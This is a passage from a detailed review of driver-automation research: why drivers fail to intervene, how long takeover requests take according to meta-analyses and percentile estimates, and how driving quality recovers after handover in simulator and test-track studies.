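Drivers can also keep trusting automation after it fails. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested 96 drivers in a modified Infiniti with partial automation, first on public roads and then on a test track in Virginia. On the track, each driver experienced either a lane departure or a slow vehicle that suddenly came into view. Trust in the car's steering rose by an average of 0.9 points on a seven-point scale over the session, and did not drop significantly after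 the surprise. But the drivers became more careful. They were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel, and the share of time they spent looking away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points.

More capable systems give drivers longer to build up trust. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) found that in heavy traffic, cars with hands-off systems went an average of 20.1 minutes between notable events, such as a poor response to another car cutting in, compared with 6.7 minutes for cars with hands-on systems. If such events came at random, about 22% of half-hour drives with a hands-off system would pass without one, compared with about 1% with a hands-on system.

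### When attention fades

People who monitor for rare events tend to become less attentive over time, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. In the first Gothenburg experiment, where drivers received no reminders, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at least once. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, while the driver stared at the centre of the steering wheel. Another driver was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. These figures cover the whole half hour, so they don't show when attention began to decline.

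Russell and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2015) in which drivers' eyes moved less from side to side and their trust in the automation rose as the drive went on. The two changes did not correlate significantly, so the experiment does not show that growing trust made drivers look around less.

Reminders reduce visual inattention. None of the 16 drivers in the second Gothenburg experiment, which used reminders, looked away for more than 8 seconds. Across the second and third experiments, drivers watched the road 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, compared with 76% in the first. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers over 354,768 miles of partial automation on the road and found them highly responsive to attention reminders. But the Gothenburg crashes happened despite such reminders,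 so a driver who looks up when reminded may still fail to act when a hazard appears.

### Mistaking which mode the car is in

The Gothenburg drivers knew that the automation was on but overestimated what it could do. In mode confusion, the driver is wrong about whether the automation, or some part of it, is on. Russell and colleagues summarise a simulator experiment by Banks and Stanton (2016) in which the display left drivers unsure whether they or the car had control. Nearly a quarter failed to take back control after a request. Mode confusion may not explain all of these failures, because drivers had been told that a request meant the system was struggling, not that it had failed.

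Differences between manufacturers could add to the confusion. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) explain that lane centering stayed on in Ford and Nissan cars while the driver steered within the lane, but not in Tesla and General Motors cars. A driver used to a Ford could steer a Tesla around a pothole, let go of the wheel and wrongly assume that the car was still steering.

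### After a false alarm and a silent error

The German vehicle inspection company DEKRA and the Dresden University of Technology tested drivers who were allowed to look away from the road. According to DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), 49 people each spent 40 minutes at the Lausitzring test track in what they believed was a conditionally automated car. A safety driver hidden behind a partition in the passenger seat controlled the car with a joystick. The participants read, answered emails or did another task of their choice.

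After several uneventful laps, some participants received a takeover request for no apparent reason, and the others received one with a "sensor malfunction" warning. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without an alert.

Participants watched the road and the car's controls for 35% of the time at first, about 44% after the false alarm and 54% after the silent error. The justified request increased their attention to traffic by about as much as the false alarm did, so the request itself seems to have made people more watchful, whether or not they could see a reason for it. The silent error always came second, so the rise after it may have been partly a delayed effect of the earlier request.

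The extra monitoring did not prepare the drivers for the drift. Nobody took over safely in time. Of the 49 drivers, six took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. The figures do not account for the other three. When the car clearly asked the drivers to take over, they had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, although four made no attempt.

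These drivers mostly failed to look at the road. Even after the first request, they spent more than half of their time on non-driving tasks, as conditional automation allows. DEKRA blames these tasks for the drivers' poor response to the drift. By contrast, nearly all the drivers who crashed at Gothenburg were looking at the road when the object came fully into view.

### Was it really expectation?

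Inattention may still have contributed to the crashes at Gothenburg. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019), which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half-hour drive. Just before the object first came into view, the drivers who crashed were, as a group, looking ahead about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last 5 seconds, while three of the 44 others did. Drivers who had watched the road less may have been slower to understand what they saw. But inattention cannot fully explain why people who were looking at the obstacle in the last 2 seconds did nothing.

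Noticing an obstacle early was evidently not enough to prevent a crash, which suggests that late perception was not the main cause. Judging by their first visible sign of surprise, drivers noticed the inflatable car about 2 seconds sooner than the bag. But they did not steer significantly sooner, and in the third experiment eight of 30 people hit each object. Noticing early may still have mattered among drivers who trusted the automated car, since those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not. That difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

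The interviews are also less clear-cut than the Victor paper's title suggests. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not perceived the object before the lead car swerved, although their eyes were on the road when the object first came into view. Some of them may have looked without seeing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues think it more likely that participants were paying attention but predicted wrongly. A surprise memory test could help distinguish between these explanations. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) gave such a test to drivers who had passed billboards in a simulator.

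Poor hand-eye coordination is another possible cause, but it cannot explain every crash. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people drove less steadily around an obstacle when they had to take over from automatic steering. Nearly half of the Gothenburg drivers who crashed, however, never steered at all.

Unclear instructions do not explain much either. Among drivers who had only eye reminders when they encountered the bag, five of the 16 who had read the manual crashed, as did four of the 15 who had attended the class. However, the researchers had told everyone that the study was about the experience of "autonomous driving", which may have weakened the message that the drivers were in charge. Some participants also said that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous, and two of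 the five who crashed in the second experiment had chosen not to intervene, though they might have done so on a real road.

Russell and colleagues tried to change drivers' expectations directly by telling half of them that the car's steering was highly capable and the other half that it was limited, regardless of its true ability. Drivers who expected more had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of the time on public roads, but they responded no more slowly to the staged events. This seems to count against the expectation account, although the training concerned only steering and the slow vehicle was a test of braking. Several attentive drivers from all the groups did not brake for it and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". Their adaptive cruise control could slow the car, so waiting was a less serious mistake than at Gothenburg.

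Tests that leave no doubt about who has to act give better evidence for the expectation account. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compares the Gothenburg crashes with a second test-track experiment, in which the car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. All the drivers took over and none crashed. The request made it clear that the car would not deal with the hazard, but it also gave drivers an earlier start, and they had used the automation for no more than about 15 minutes. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest adding an alert to the original scenario and varying how much drivers expect a hazard and how well they know the car's limits.

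## How quickly do drivers respond to a takeover request?

In most experiments, drivers take an average of 2 to 3.5 seconds to respond to a takeover request. This range comes from *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017), which compared 25 papers. A few of those papers reported much longer averages, and individual drivers can be slower still.

The largest collection of takeover times is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It pools the results of 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car, and the rest used simulators. Many tested several conditions, so the studies supplied 520 average takeover times. The mean of these averages is 2.72 seconds.

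Average response times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because researchers asked drivers to do very different things. In an experiment by de Winter and colleagues (2016), drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. The longest average comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018), in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry.

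### Why 1.45 seconds is not the spread between drivers

Zhang's team also reports a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much the 520 averages differ from one another. Each average smooths out the differences between the people in its group. If individual times have a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, for example, the averages of repeated groups of 20 drivers would vary by only about 0.4 seconds (1.8 divided by the square root of 20). Most of the 1.45 seconds must therefore come from differences between experiments, such as their time budgets, alerts and tasks.

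The studies do not show that 95% of drivers respond within 5.1 seconds. A designer of takeover requests could arrive at that figure by mistaking 2.72 and 1.45 seconds for the mean and standard deviation of individual drivers' response times and assuming a normal distribution.

The pooled mean is probably also too low, because it leaves out people who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

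### Three ways to compare the studies

The most direct of Zhang's three methods compares conditions within a study. For example, when an experiment tested drivers both with and without a phone in their hands, the researchers subtracted one average takeover time from the other, then averaged these differences across studies. Because the other conditions stayed the same, the difference is good evidence that the phone caused the delay. They made 21 such comparisons, each using 4 to 17 studies.

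They also correlated 18 features of the experiments with the average takeover times across all the studies. This uses far more data, but it can mislead when features occur together. For example, drivers were faster when they had to choose between braking and steering (2.66 seconds) than when they only had to keep the car in its lane on a straight road (3.43 seconds). A harder decision is unlikely to make people faster, but the scenarios that required a choice also tended to be more urgent.

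The third method is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates all the effects together while allowing each study its own general level:

ln(takeover time) = constant + effects of the conditions + study term + remaining error

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply. It predicts that a driver in conditional automation who gets an audible, urgent request while doing a hands-free visual task will take over in 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to account for other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so the predicted time when both apply is about 3.25 seconds.

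The table compares differences within studies with the changes the model predicts from its 2.15-second baseline. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies, too few for the researchers' significance test to detect any effect.

| Condition | Difference within studies | Change in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long time budget or low urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
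| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Sound in the alert | −1.41 s* | −0.51 s |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s* | +0.43 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s* | not included |

More than three quarters of the variation the model leaves unexplained is between studies. Laboratories evidently differ in ways the researchers could not code, perhaps including driving speed, the loudness of the alert and how tired the participants were. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which conditions slow drivers down than for predicting takeover time in a new car.

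### Where later reviews agree and disagree

Later reviews confirm some of these effects and contradict others. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies of partial and conditional automation, according to NRSO, a road safety website of the National Technical University of Athens. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives a regression equation in which each extra second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds to the average takeover time. This agrees with Zhang's finding that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time.

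But the equation also adds 2.3 seconds for urgent takeovers and subtracts 0.68 seconds for each step up in traffic volume. Zhang's team found the opposite for both. The Athens equation rests on differences between studies, so other features of the experiments could explain these results. For example, it adds 0.9 seconds when a study had unequal numbers of men and women. That imbalance is unlikely to slow down individual drivers, so the variable probably reflects some other difference between the studies. Comparisons within studies are better evidence on urgency and traffic.

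Other reviews focus on what the driver was doing before the request. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 papers. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) considered only conditional automation. Both found that visual tasks slow drivers and that occupying the hands adds to the delay, as Zhang's team had found.

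In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues listed 23 factors that influence takeover time and concluded that no single takeover time applies to every situation. They did not conduct a meta-analysis because they saw little value in estimating the same average effects again.

### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Urgency has one of the largest effects in all three of Zhang's analyses. Across the studies, takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, 3.03 seconds in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang's team explains this with Summala's (2000) distinction between how fast drivers can react and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take over.

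But takeover time rises much more slowly than the time budget. In an experiment by Shahini and colleagues (2023), summarised by Liang and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.05 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.60 seconds with a 10-second budget. The increase was 0.11 seconds for each extra second of budget, the same as in the Athens equation. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets from 3 to 15 seconds and found that the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds to a peak of 3.47 with an 11-second budget, then fell to 3.08 with a 15-second budget. Clark and Feng (2017) found that drivers were no slower with a 7.5-second budget than with a 4.5-second one.

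Urgency can speed drivers up only so much. Eriksson cites an experiment by Payre and colleagues (2016) in which drivers who had only 2 seconds to respond took 4.3 seconds on average. Response times alone don't show how drivers use a longer time budget or whether they make fewer errors with it.

Eriksson also measured takeover times without time pressure. In a fixed-base simulator at the University of Southampton, 26 people used automated driving on a motorway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car asked them to take control or to hand it back, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. The median time to take control was 4.6 seconds when drivers had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine.

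Eriksson's drivers took control by pressing a button on a tablet, so these medians are not strictly comparable with the 2.72-second average. They do suggest how long drivers take when they can choose their own moment, as they probably can when a car approaches a planned motorway exit. Eriksson argues that designers should not base such routine handovers on response times measured in emergencies.

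### What the driver was holding or looking at

Much of the delay from non-driving tasks comes from having to put something down. Across Zhang's studies, takeover time averaged 3.61 seconds when drivers held a device and 2.54 seconds when they did not. Takeover time did not correlate with whether a task used the hands (2.72 seconds with manual tasks and 2.74 without), perhaps because drivers tapping a fixed screen have nothing to put down. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request.

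Shi and Bengler report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Having to put a task away had an effect of 0.63. If individual takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, that is a delay of about 0.9 seconds. Doing a visual task rather than a non-visual one had an effect of 0.33, or about 0.5 seconds on the same assumption.

Drivers doing any active task took longer to take over than those just monitoring the road, with an effect of 0.66. Shi and Bengler therefore warn that experiments in which people only watch the road will underestimate takeover times in conditionally automated cars, since many people want these cars so that they can do something else.

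Purely mental tasks seem to matter less. Zhang's team found that tasks that load working memory had no significant effect. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), a phone conversation lengthened takeover time by only about 0.15 seconds on average across the six combinations of age group and traffic density. Hu and colleagues found that tasks with visual, mental and manual demands caused more delay than tasks with only visual and mental demands, but most of the other factors they expected to change these effects were not significant.

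The effect of automation level on takeover time is hard to separate from the effect of the task. Takeover time averaged 2.14 seconds in Zhang's studies of partial automation and 2.80 seconds at higher levels, and the Athens equation adds 0.31 seconds for conditional automation. But drivers who only have to take over when asked often have a longer time budget and are holding something, so the automation level itself may not be what slows them down.

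### Alerts, traffic and practice

Drivers respond faster to a takeover request they can hear or feel than to one they can only see. Within studies, sound and vibration each cut response time by an average of 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request, but few studies made these comparisons. The mixed-effects model estimates a smaller saving of 0.51 seconds for sound. Adding vibration to an audible request saves another 0.35 seconds.

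An experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), tabulated by Liang and colleagues, also suggests a smaller effect. Drivers watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.23 to a sound and 1.97 to both together. Adding vibration saved only another 0.02 seconds. The benefit of sound probably depends on where the driver is looking.

Other vehicles slow the response because the driver has to check them before acting. In the Körber experiment, younger drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Most of the delay appeared once traffic exceeded about 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane.

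Practice has a larger effect. Drivers were about 1 second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for example from the weather or a regular schedule. Zhang's team notes that 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many pooled averages include practised responses. A driver whose car issues its first request after months of uneventful driving may take considerably longer than 2.72 seconds.

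### Age, drowsiness and sleep

Zhang's team found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, although older drivers generally react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. Six studies compared age groups directly, some with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70. Older drivers may compensate for their slower reactions by becoming less absorbed in other tasks, or by taking over promptly even when there is no need to hurry.

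Across studies, groups with a higher average age take slightly longer to respond. The Athens equation adds 0.034 seconds per year of average age, or about 1 second for a group that is 30 years older. But Zhang's team found that studies with more realistic simulators tended to have older participants, so the age effect may partly reflect the type of experiment. Individual experiments also disagree. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, while Körber's age groups hardly differed.

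There is much less evidence about drowsiness. Liang and colleagues define it as a strong inclination to sleep, which slows perception and movement. They distinguish it from fatigue, a broader exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or long, monotonous monitoring. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Zhang's team could not estimate the effect of either because too few studies had recorded the drivers' state.

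The closest figure is for drivers who had their eyes closed before the request. They took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers without another task, based on five or fewer studies. A person can close their eyes without falling asleep, so this delay does not show how long a sleeping driver would need. The Athens equation contains a term called "Driver Alert", which subtracts 4.1 seconds. The term almost certainly refers to whether the car alerted the driver, not to drowsiness, since the summary of the review lists takeover alerts among the factors studied and does not mention drowsiness.

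### How slow are the slowest drivers?

Some drivers can take much longer than average to respond. In Eriksson's simulator, the slowest response without another task took 25.75 seconds, more than five times the median, and the slowest after reading took 20.99 seconds.

Most papers report only a mean and sometimes a standard deviation, but the two together are enough to estimate roughly how long the slowest drivers take. In Li's simulator experiment, younger drivers who were reading in light traffic when they got a low-urgency request had a mean takeover time of 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds, as tabulated by Liang and colleagues.

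The calculation assumes that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The standard deviation (σ) and mean (μ) of the logarithms follow from the published figures:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.79 / 3.61)²) ≈ 0.220, so σ ≈ 0.469

μ = ln(3.61) − 0.220 / 2 ≈ 1.174

On a bell curve, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, and 99% lie below the mean plus 2.326 standard deviations. Converting back from logarithms gives the takeover times:

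95th percentile = e^(1.174 + 1.645 × 0.469) ≈ 7.0 seconds

99th percentile = e^(1.174 + 2.326 × 0.469) ≈ 9.6 seconds

One driver in 20 would take longer than 7.0 seconds to respond to a takeover request, and one in 100 would take longer than 9.6 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 120 metres during the average response and 320 metres in 9.6 seconds. If a fleet of cars issued 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 100 responses would take longer than 9.6 seconds.

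A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 99th percentile at only 7.8 seconds. It would also imply that about 2% of drivers respond before the request, which is impossible.

The lognormal assumption has some support. Eriksson describes the takeover times in his study as lognormal. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median in 14 studies that reported both. The median of 3.2 seconds calculated for Li's drivers gives almost the same ratio.

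Even so, very slow responses may be more common than the curve for Li's drivers predicts. On that curve, a response as far above the median as Eriksson's slowest would occur about once in 9,000 requests, but Eriksson recorded one among only about 300 responses in that condition. Eriksson's drivers were under no time pressure and Li's request was not urgent, so neither result shows how many people would be this slow in an emergency.

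A mean is therefore a poor basis for design, because about 41% of drivers in the lognormal example are slower than average. A small change in the mean can also hide a larger change among the slowest drivers. Zhang's team found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. In their model, holding a device raises the mean from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. If the ratio of spread to mean stays the same as among Li's drivers, the 99th percentile rises from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds, an increase of 1.5 seconds compared with about half a second in the mean.

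Eriksson recommends designing for the range of drivers instead of the average. He notes that designers of physical equipment commonly try to fit everyone from the 5th-percentile woman to the 95th-percentile man. But a takeover request that gives 95% of drivers enough time still leaves one in 20 without it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget, and that accidents may come from responses slower than even the 99.999th percentile, for instance when a driver is asleep.

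## What goes wrong after the driver has taken over, and does more warning time help?

A driver can switch off the automation by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel a few degrees, without having understood the traffic. A short takeover time therefore doesn't mean the driver will avoid the hazard safely. Drivers who have just taken over may brake or change lane without checking the mirrors, begin to avoid an obstacle too late, or steer so unsteadily that the car leaves its lane. Some start driving while still doing what they were doing before the takeover.

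### Driving before putting the phone away

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports experiments in which 97 people drove simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. (A "user in charge" is someone in the driving seat who doesn't have to watch the road while the car drives itself.) After 2 to 4 minutes on a motorway, the car issued a takeover request because roadworks were coming up or a traffic jam had cleared. Participants had 30 seconds to respond and took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

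Many drivers took control before they had stopped using their phones. At UCL, only 12% of those playing a game on a handheld phone stopped completely and put it away, compared with 83% at Loughborough. When the phone was in a cradle showing a film, the figures were 16% at UCL and 44% at Loughborough. Some games kept playing music from the passenger seat, and drivers glanced back at them or tried to switch them off while driving. Others drove while still holding a pen or a cup. But over 90% of those reading a magazine put it away.

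A driver who leaves a game running can record a shorter takeover time than one who puts the phone away first. The median time with the handheld phone was shorter at UCL (3.7 seconds) than at Loughborough (4.4 seconds), but the difference was not significant. Loughborough's drivers also had to say "Ready to drive" instead of using the controls.

Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the takeover request. They were also supposed to slow from 68 to 60 mph for the roadworks, or speed up from 37 to 45 mph as the jam cleared, but 17% of participants at UCL and 10% at Loughborough did not reach the target speed within 30 seconds.

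Drivers may check their mirrors more if the car prompts them. *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) compared two takeover messages during an emergency handover. Of the drivers first told to check for hazards, 36% looked in both side mirrors. Of those told only to resume control, 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. The extra checks did not clearly improve their driving afterwards, but there was little traffic and no need to change lane.

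### Taking control early but avoiding late

In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) measured separately when drivers took control and when they began to avoid a collision. Seventy-five people, in five groups of 15, used automated driving at 70 mph in the moving simulator at Leeds. For 100 seconds before each event, the researchers varied how much the drivers could see by covering the road scene with grey "fog". Some drivers also had to either repeat spoken numbers or answer quiz questions on the screen.

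The fog then cleared and a flashing yellow symbol appeared. This was not a takeover request. It told drivers that the car was uncertain, and they had to decide for themselves whether to intervene. In two of the six events, the vehicle ahead braked hard 3 seconds later, at 5 metres per second squared. The average times, counted from the moment the fog cleared or the task ended, were:

| During automation | Took control | Began to avoid the vehicle |
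| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s |
| Clear view and spoken numbers | 4.11 s | 4.93 s |
| Light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s |
| Heavy fog and quiz | 4.39 s | 4.96 s |
| Heavy fog | 4.53 s | 5.10 s |

Drivers who had seen less of the road took control significantly later, but they did not start avoiding the vehicle ahead significantly later. Those with a clear view waited about 1.25 seconds between taking control and acting, while those in heavy fog waited less than half as long. Drivers had nothing to avoid until the vehicle ahead braked. After that, the growth of its image seems to have determined when they acted, much as it does in manual driving.

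The researchers could analyse 124 of the 150 critical events, and 16 of these ended in a collision. In every collision, the driver began to act after the inverse time to collision had passed about 0.3 per second, when less than 3.3 seconds remained before impact at the current closing speed. All 16 drivers only braked, while others who reacted equally late avoided the vehicle by steering.

Steering can still avoid a collision when it is too late to stop by braking. Suppose a car is closing on a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 27 metres. This calculation leaves out the time the tyres need to build up force. It also assumes that the next lane is free, and a driver who has not checked the mirrors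 doesn't know whether it is.

Louw and colleagues conclude that designers should try to get drivers to start avoiding hazards early, rather than aim for short takeover times. However, their data suggest that taking over early may also help. In 14 of the analysed events, the driver took control or reacted before the vehicle ahead braked, and none of these ended in a collision. With 16 collisions in 124 events, a group of 14 would have no collisions by chance about 13% of the time if the events were independent, so the experiment cannot show whether taking over early helps.

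It is also hard to judge a takeover from its outcome. In 13 of the excluded events, the car missed the vehicle ahead by drifting slowly into another lane, and the researchers could not tell whether the driver had meant to steer. All 16 collisions happened in the first critical event, so drivers who have never faced such a situation are probably at greater risk than the averages suggest. The experiment also included a collision alarm, which may have prompted some of the late responses.

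### What two extra seconds bought

The Gold experiment (2013), which compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds, suggests that a short budget mainly makes the manoeuvre rougher. Drivers given 5 seconds made their first deliberate input 0.8 seconds sooner on average, but then braked or swerved harder, and Gold's team judged their lane changes riskier.

Neither group did as well as people who had been driving manually. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, report that Gold's drivers began steering 0.86 seconds later than manual drivers with the 5-second budget and 1.47 seconds later with the 7-second budget. Their accelerations were two to three times as high as those of manual drivers, and some left their lane. Drivers with the 7-second budget used 0.8 of their 2 extra seconds before acting and had the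 other 1.2 left for the manoeuvre, so their longer delay need not mean a worse response.

In most simulator experiments of this kind, the hazard appears at the same moment as the takeover request. A manual driver can steer immediately, while a driver using automation has to put something down and reach for the wheel first. Some of the poor driving after automation may therefore come from starting late rather than from a loss of skill.

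### A request before the hazard appears

Pipkorn and colleagues tested this by giving drivers time to prepare. On a test track near Gothenburg, 48 Volvo Cars employees followed another car for 30 minutes until it swerved to reveal an inflatable car about 3 seconds ahead. In the earlier Gothenburg experiments, 28% of drivers supervising partial automation crashed in this scenario. This time, 33 of the employees rode in a car they believed was conditionally automated, though a hidden human was driving it. They could read or use a phone, and they received a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. The other 15 drove with adaptive cruise control and steered themselves.

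Nobody crashed. The group averages show how the extra notice helped:

| | Cruise control | 9 s notice | 18 s notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the obstacle before the car ahead swerved | 15 of 15 | 6 of 17 | 12 of 16 |
| Steering began after the swerve | 0.47 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
| Time left before the obstacle when steering began | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |

Drivers with 18 seconds' notice did not react faster than those using cruise control when they had to swerve. They had more time left because they had already slowed down, often after glimpsing the obstacle from the top of a hill. One passage in the results links more of this early braking to the late request, but the abstract and discussion both link it to the early request. The drivers with 18 seconds' notice also swerved most gently, and the highest sideways acceleration with cruise control was on average 1.4 times theirs.

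Drivers given 18 seconds' notice took little longer to get ready than those given 9. Both groups put their hands on the wheel after 2.7 seconds, and the 18-second group switched off the automation after 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.4 for the 9-second group. But three people in the 18-second group needed 10 seconds or more. One was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat, and the other two didn't press the buttons correctly the first time. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, with only 9 seconds' notice.

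The comparison with Gold's results has limits. The Gothenburg drivers had a longer time budget and also received the request before the hazard came into view, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. They also drove at no more than 70 km/h, on a closed track with no other traffic. To give 18 seconds' notice on a motorway at 120 km/h, a car needs information about an obstacle 600 metres ahead. The researchers suggest that vehicles could warn each other by radio.

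### Does automation leave drivers worse at driving?

"Automation aftereffects" are poorer manual driving after a period of automation, such as slower responses and harsher manoeuvres. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test for them on the same track, in which 17 Volvo employees steered through a narrow course of cones that resembled roadworks. Each drove it once after 4.5 minutes of automation, once after 14 minutes, and twice while driving manually. During automation they played a game on a tablet. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone, and 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view.

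No one crashed, and the drivers began steering no later after automation than in manual driving. They started 3.4 seconds before the cones after the short period of automation, 3.2 seconds before them after the long one, and 3.0 seconds before them in the manual drive.

Their driving was slightly rougher after automation. The average top speed rose from 65 to 68 km/h, and the highest sideways acceleration rose from 1.28 to about 1.5 m/s². The car may have slowed while drivers searched for the accelerator, making them speed up to catch the vehicle ahead. But the manual drives always came first, so people may simply have driven faster later because they knew the course.

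The length of the automated period most clearly affected the handover. After 14 minutes of automation, four of the 17 drivers failed to switch it off at the first attempt because they did not hold the buttons down for the required 0.6 seconds. Nobody made this mistake after 4.5 minutes. The researchers suspect that drivers absorbed in the game clicked the buttons as they would in an ordinary car.

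Two earlier simulator studies, cited in the test-track study, found more collisions, loss of control or higher sideways accelerations after longer periods of automation. One compared 10 minutes with an hour, and the other 25 minutes with 50. The small effects on the test track therefore may not apply to a driver who has not touched the wheel for an hour.

### How long recovery takes

Drivers can take a while to settle back into driving even when there is no hazard to avoid. Pampel, Large and colleagues tested 16 people in a simulator at the University of Nottingham for *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*. The car followed a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph, and the traffic dispersed just before the automation ended. The car gave drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice, and they could not take over sooner. Each driver experienced both notice periods, with and without a tablet game to play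 during automation.

Drivers sped up sooner when the road cleared if they had 50 seconds' notice rather than 5. They averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute with the longer notice and 60.7 mph with the shorter, though the difference had mostly disappeared by the end of that minute. The earlier acceleration suggests that they had used the time to understand that the jam was over. But speeding up sooner doesn't necessarily mean driving more safely, and there was no significant difference in how drivers scanned the road.

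Position in the lane took longer to settle when drivers had not been playing the game and had only 5 seconds' notice. Their side-to-side variation was still decreasing 20 to 25 seconds after the handover. When these drivers had 50 seconds' notice, it fell significantly only in the first 10 seconds. Drivers who had been playing the game showed no clear settling period with either amount of notice. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept drivers alert, or that those without it had turned the wheel trying to take control early. The study had only 16 participants, so both explanations are tentative.

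Drivers learn to recover faster with practice. In the five-day experiment by Large and colleagues, 49 people made a simulated 30-minute commute each day, including about 20 minutes of automated driving. On normal days, the car gave them a prompt to prepare 60 seconds before the handover and a prompt to resume control 10 seconds before it.

On the first day, the car drifted to the left after the handover until its centre was on average more than 2 metres from the middle of the lane, and it had not returned to its lane after 10 seconds. On the second and third days, drivers needed about 8 seconds to get it back. On the last two days, it stayed within the lane, although it still drifted by 0.5 to 0.8 metres. The drivers improved even though they watched the road less during automation, for about a third of the time on the first day and less than a fifth on the last.

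Some of that improvement may have come from drivers getting used to the simulator's steering, since the researchers did not compare the drift with the drivers' manual driving before automation began. Drivers could also have meant to move into the left-hand lane, but the researchers doubt this because the drivers usually steered back.

The UK government experiments do not give a dependable recovery time. In the roadworks drives, drivers with no other task took an average of 18.9 seconds to slow to the target speed at UCL and 2.6 seconds at Loughborough, measured from 75 metres before the speed sign. The gap probably reflects differences between the simulators or procedures. Another simulator study, by Merat and colleagues (2014), found that drivers needed up to 40 seconds to stabilise their driving, while a study on public roads cited in *Automation Aftereffects* found that they did so within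 5 seconds. There is no single recovery time, because steering, speed and awareness of traffic recover at different rates.

### Can a driver have too much warning?

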